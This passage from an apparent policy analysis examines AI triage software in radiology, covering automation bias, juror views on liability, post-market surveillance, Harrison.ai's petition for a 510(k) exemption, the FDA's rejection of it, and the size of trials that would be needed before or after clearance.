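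The AI's estimates also slowed radiologists by about 4% in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Thompson and colleagues assumed in their queueing model that a triage tool does not affect reading time, because nobody had measured the effect. In the earlier example with 8 scans an hour, a 4% longer reading time would raise the average wait from 24 minutes to about 31. A simple flag may slow radiologists less than a set of probabilities, but on a busy list even a small delay per scan accumulates and makes later scans wait longer.

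### How jurors judge a missed flag

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. It describes an "AI penalty" for radiologists who miss an abnormality that the AI detected. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half the jurors sided with the patient. The share fell to a third when jurors learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

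Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that a follow-up study in 2026 randomised nearly 300 mock jurors to one of two versions of a case in which the AI flagged a bleed and the radiologist missed it. According to Penn State, jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, than if the radiologist had read it both before and after. This is a concern for radiologists who use triage tools, which normally flag a scan before its only reading.

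Fear of a lawsuit could lead radiologists to report doubtful bleeds or request more scans whenever the tool raises a flag, because agreeing with the software may seem safer even when it is wrong. In Del Gaizo's survey, 21 of 65 respondents felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI, and one worried that it could "frame" them. However, the studies used hypothetical cases, and according to AJMC (2026), the follow-up cannot predict real-world outcomes.

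### Which remedies might work?

Training is the easiest remedy, but a short course may not be enough. Before the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's output, read about its accuracy and answered comprehension questions, yet they still combined its estimates badly with their own. Training on a tool's particular weaknesses may be more useful. In its letter, the FDA advises doctors to find out which arteries a stroke tool covers, and a hospital could also show radiologists the thin subdural bleeds that its tool tends to miss.

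Hiding the AI's result until the radiologist has read the scan once should prevent automation bias in that first reading, and it may reduce liability. However, a triage tool has to act before the reading. Geisinger's software did so without revealing its result, by changing routine scans to "stat". *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* reports that the radiologists did not know the software had reprioritised the scans. Radiologists who cannot tell which scans lack a flag have no reason to read those scans less carefully. This approach works when the tool reorders a reading list, but not when it sends an alert to a specialist's phone.

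Some developers withhold the AI's uncertain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on cases that the AI got wrong. Clinicians' treatment decisions were right 62% of the time without AI, 50% with it, and 55% when the system withheld uncertain predictions. But withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss more cases. They may have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance, as they could with an unflagged scan.

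Radiologists would know how much to trust each flag if the PPV were shown beside it. According to the RSNA, Dratsch has similarly suggested showing the probability of each output. In one normal mammogram from the study by Taib and colleagues, the software's marks had suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%. Six of ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall without AI, and two did so with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

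Showing radiologists the equivalent number on every unflagged scan could backfire, because they might well read those scans faster. With the accuracy Viz ICH had in its test and a prevalence of 10%, about one unflagged head CT in 117 would show bleeding.

Auditing unflagged scans could show whether automation bias exists, though it would not prevent it. A hospital could run the software silently for a period, then switch on the flags and compare how many of the software's missed bleeds the radiologists found in each period. A second reader would have to review unflagged scans to find bleeds that both the software and the first radiologist had missed. At 50 head CTs a day, with the same prevalence and accuracy, the software would miss about 128 bleeds a year. The audit would need about 280 bleeds missed by the software in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in radiologists'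 sensitivity for them from 96% to 90%. That would take one hospital more than two years for each period, so several hospitals would have to pool their scans.

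## Could checks after sale replace review before it?

Checks after sale could not currently replace FDA review of triage tools, because hardly anyone records the errors these tools make in use. In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let established makers sell new tools without a 510(k), in exchange for closer monitoring. The FDA refused in April 2026. Some critics want stricter review instead, with studies in patients before a tool goes on sale.

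### Why a missed flag seldom becomes a report

The FDA tracks the safety of devices on sale mainly through MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a database of adverse event reports. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues linked AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Over 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, chiefly a microbe-identification system and a blood glucose meter. Only two concerned tools under QAS, the main product code for triage, and none concerned tools under QFM. For comparison, a tool as accurate as Viz ICH was in its test would miss two or three bleeds a week at a single hospital doing 50 head CTs a day.

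Few misses count as malfunctions. A tool with a sensitivity of 93% is expected to miss seven bleeds in 100, so no single miss shows that anything is wrong. If sensitivity fell to 80%, each extra miss would look like the seven expected ones. As Babic and colleagues point out, such a problem appears only across many patients, while each MAUDE report covers one patient.

When the software misses a bleed, the radiologist usually finds it when the scan's turn comes. The American College of Radiology (2026) told the FDA that radiologists who disagree with the software rarely stop work to report the disagreement, and instead write the correct finding in the radiology report. If the radiologist misses the bleed too, nobody may know that the software was wrong. If a patient gets worse while the scan waits an extra half hour to be read, the treating doctor has little reason to suspect the reading order.

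A useless tool may also go unreported. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage product so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. No one files a report because the product hasn't malfunctioned or hurt anyone.

### What product recalls show

Audits have found recalls for about one AI device in 20. In a recall, the maker corrects or withdraws a faulty device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found recalls for 40 of 691 devices (5.8%), *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) for 60 of 950 (6.3%), and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) for 43 of 903 (4.8%).

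These rates are probably too high for triage tools, because the lists include scanners and other machines. Ren and colleagues found product recalls for 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, but for only 2.1% of standalone software such as triage tools. The reasons that Lin and colleagues list include a cracked probe handle and lubricating grease that left marks on images. They give low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment as the example for only one of their 40 devices. The audits also leave out ordinary software updates, which makers can use to correct poor accuracy.

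Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported validation had higher odds of a product recall (odds ratio 2.8, 95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). They did not adjust for hardware, which can break in ways that no accuracy study would predict. Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and found a much weaker link. Devices with missing information about clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to have a product recall at any given time (interval 0.84 to 3.52), so there may be no difference.

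Lee and colleagues also report that 43% of product recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. Part of this gap may arise because many AI devices had not been on sale long enough to have late recalls.

### Updates that the FDA agrees to in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a maker update its software without a new submission each time. According to Allyn's report of a talk by Krishna Juluru, an FDA medical officer, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they should have. For example, the maker of a tool that detects bleeding could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release a new version only if sensitivity and specificity both stay above 90% on test scans.

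The FDA reviews the plan but not the result of each test, so it relies on the maker to follow the plan. If the maker tests every update on the same scans, the results also become less reliable with each reuse, as with the test sets for Annalise Enterprise.

The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had such a plan, 15 of them in radiology. Allyn gives a later total of more than 110 devices. Most makers still don't use one, which Patryk Dabek and colleagues call a "missed opportunity" in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

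The RSNA wants the FDA to make these plans mandatory. It also wants makers to publish a history of every version and keep old versions available, so that a hospital can find out why its tool has started to behave differently.

### What hospitals and a registry can notice

A PCCP covers only changes the manufacturer makes to the tool. To notice drift from other causes, a hospital has to compare the tool's flags with its radiologists' diagnoses.

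A small hospital can take a long time to detect a decline in a tool's performance. Suppose a tool's sensitivity for bleeding falls from 93% to 85%. The hospital would need about 100 patients with bleeding to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If it does ten head CTs a day and one in ten shows bleeding, that takes 100 days. In that time, the tool would miss about 15 bleeds instead of seven.

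The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares the performance of AI tools at each site with national benchmarks. Twenty hospitals of this size would together see 100 patients with bleeding in five days, soon enough to catch a faulty update that reached all of them. A problem with one hospital's scanner would still take 100 days to show in that hospital's figures.

Checks after sale also take work, and the American College of Radiology notes that US radiology providers get no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring AI. Large hospitals may be able to absorb the cost, but most practices will have to rely on the vendor's assurances. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, suggests that vendors could collect performance data in the background and send it to registries. That would save hospitals work, but vendors would then supply the data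 used to judge their own products.

### Harrison.ai's petition

On 15 January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the FDA's parent department had already proposed ending 510(k) review for a range of devices, including AI and detection software. AuntMinnie reported that the department used MAUDE to decide which devices were safe enough to exempt. The Biden administration withdrew the proposal that April for lack of "adequate scientific support", and found no evidence that the department had consulted the FDA.

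Harrison.ai's petition was narrower. It would let a company with one cleared triage tool sell other triage tools without a new 510(k), according to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2025). A company with a cleared detection or diagnosis product could likewise sell new products of either type, but a triage clearance would not exempt detection or diagnosis products, or vice versa. The special controls would still require the maker to test each new tool, but the FDA would not review the results before sale.

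In exchange, makers would have to monitor each tool in use, let hospitals export its results, include the instructions in the software and supply only sites that train their users. If the FDA did not respond within 180 days, the petition would count as granted under the law.

Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, yet AI assists with only around 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. It adds that radiologists in Sydney or London can use a tool that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings. In *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, Carey reports the petition's argument that makers often cut down their products for the US market because clearance is so burdensome. Another argument in the petition was that few adverse events had involved these types of device.

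The shortage of radiologists is a weaker argument for triage tools than for other kinds of software. A triage tool does not reduce radiologists' work, although it can help urgent patients more when radiologists are short-staffed. The cost argument is also weaker for triage, because Harrison.ai objects mainly to multi-reader studies, which makers of triage tools seldom have to run.

The need for FDA clearance may not be the main reason for the low use of AI. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025 alone, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Hospitals may be making little use of the tools because nobody pays them to use or monitor them, or because they doubt the benefit.

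### Objections and proposed changes

Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The RSNA argued that failures of radiology AI may go unnoticed, and that a maker's success with mammograms does not predict success with lung nodules. It proposed letting hospitals, as well as makers, report changes in a tool's performance directly to the FDA.

In its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), the National Center for Health Research, a think tank, pointed to an earlier generation of mammogram detection software that hospitals adopted widely before there was good evidence that it helped patients. A large study later found that the software did not improve sensitivity, specificity or the cancer detection rate. The think tank would keep 510(k) review for urgent triage tools unless strong prospective evidence showed that they were safe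 and beneficial.

The American College of Radiology proposed ten changes in case the FDA granted the petition, but did not ask the agency to reject it. A maker's earlier clearance would have to be for the same type of device and a similar kind of scan and disease. A clearance for a program with one narrow task would not normally cover a foundation model. These limits would stop a company from getting an easy product cleared in order to sell harder ones without review. The college would also restrict exempt tools to hospitals that join a national registry. It gave its own registry, Assess-AI, as an example, so it has an interest in that proposal.

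The college also noted that exempt tools would no longer have a public 510(k) summary. These summaries contain errors, but they are often the only place where a hospital can find a tool's weaknesses before buying it. Viz ICH's 60% sensitivity for subarachnoid haemorrhage, for example, comes from one. The college asked for a public summary of each exempt tool and of its results in use.

### The FDA's answer

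The FDA rejected the petition in a letter dated 1 April 2026. Aguilar (2026) notes in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* that the agency did so despite the Trump administration's mandate to remove barriers for health AI companies.

The petition assumed that a maker with one clearance knows how to develop the next tool. The FDA replied that a clearance shows only that one device is equivalent to its predicate. It cited all the devices it had cleared under one product code over several years. It had put each of those submissions on hold, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had a similar product on the market.

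*Closing the AI Innovation Gap* uses the same figure to argue that the FDA's expectations are the problem, though it says testing was the reason for the holds "in most cases". A hold rate of 100% is compatible with both views. It counts against the petition's assumption, because the FDA put experienced makers' submissions on hold as often as those from new makers. But the FDA eventually cleared all these devices, and the holds could have led to better software, narrower claims or just more paperwork. Data on how often makers dropped findings to satisfy the FDA would help, but Harrison.ai says the agency does not systematically track this.

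The FDA added that much of the work on one triage tool may not carry over to another. A tool for blocked arteries and one for collapsed lungs need different clinical experts, scans and ways to establish the right answer. This is reasonable, but somewhat inconsistent with the FDA's acceptance of a stroke tool as the predicate for a mammography tool. If so little carries over, testing each tool protects patients far more than comparing it with its predicate.

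According to the petition, radiologists would readily notice any change in the software that affected safety. The FDA answered with the example of mammograms, where a radiologist often cannot tell whether the software is right without a biopsy. This objection is weaker for bleeding in the brain, because the radiologist can usually tell from the scan whether there is bleeding. Even then, a radiologist would notice one wrong flag much more easily than a fall in sensitivity.

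The FDA also objected that each maker would assess the risks of its own device and decide how to address them. Carey reports that the petition gave the agency no means of evaluating these plans. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that the agency concluded the exemption was against the public interest and beyond its legal powers.

According to Aguilar, the FDA gave two answers to the argument based on the low number of reported harms. It said that failures such as false positives are not recorded as adverse events, and that FDA review may itself be one reason the number is low. The very small number of MAUDE reports on triage tools supports the first answer. The second is hard to test because no triage tool has legally reached the US market without review.

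The FDA suggested that makers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) instead. Harrison.ai replied that these plans do not solve its main problem, since the agency would still want the same evidence for tools that detect many findings.

### What trials before clearance would take

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective studies before clearance, or issue clearances that lapse if the maker does not supply confirming data. They do not estimate the cost, but the number of patients gives some idea of it.

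The table shows how large a randomised trial must be to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from bleeding in the brain. It assumes that ten hospitals take part, each doing 50 head CTs a day, and that one scan in ten shows bleeding.

| Fall in mortality | Patients with bleeding | Head CTs | Time to enrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 25% | 2,500 | 25,000 | 50 days |
| 30% to 28% | 16,000 | 160,000 | 11 months |
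| 30% to 29% | 65,000 | 650,000 | 3.6 years |

A trial to detect whether a tool prevents one death in six would be quick, but a flag that saves a few minutes is unlikely to have so large an effect. A fall of one percentage point is more plausible, but a trial to detect it would take so long that the maker would probably have replaced the software before it ended. If the FDA required proof of fewer deaths before every clearance, it would keep most triage tools off the market, including any that work.

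Trials that measure time are much smaller than trials that measure recovery. The Houston stroke trial needed only 243 patients. Such a trial cannot show whether patients recover better, but requiring one would stop makers from selling tools that save no time.

The need for a trial also depends on what happens when the software is wrong. It is greatest for software that reports mammograms without a radiologist, because nobody would notice a missed cancer. Among triage tools, the need is greater for one that reorders a whole worklist for eleven findings than for one that sends a phone alert without changing the order. Software that flags collapsed vertebrae so that patients can be referred to a bone health clinic hardly needs a trial before sale.

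One trial could serve several products. Whether an earlier reading helps patients with bleeding probably depends more on the hospital than on which company's software flags the scan. The FDA could require a trial for the first tool of each kind and let later makers rely on it if their tools are as accurate and present their flags in the same way. Claims of substantial equivalence would then rest on evidence about patients with the same disease.

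### Clearance with a follow-up study

The FDA could also clear a tool based on the usual accuracy tests and then require a study in hospitals. This may not need a new law, because the Federal Register notice lists post-market surveillance and patient registries among the special controls that existing law allows.

A maker has little reason to hurry such a study, since a disappointing result could hurt sales of a product already on the market. An expiry date would give the maker a reason to hurry. Tinglong Dai, who worked on the study by Lee and colleagues, wants either proper human studies before clearance or approvals that expire unless there is evidence that the tool works (Optometry Times, 2025). But an expiry date could also deprive hospitals of a useful tool because its maker ran a poor study.

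Delaying the study also makes a fair comparison harder, because researchers may become reluctant to withhold the tool, as happened in Houston. A maker could avoid this by starting the study at launch. It is unlikely to install the software at its first 20 hospitals on the same day, so it could randomize the order of installation.
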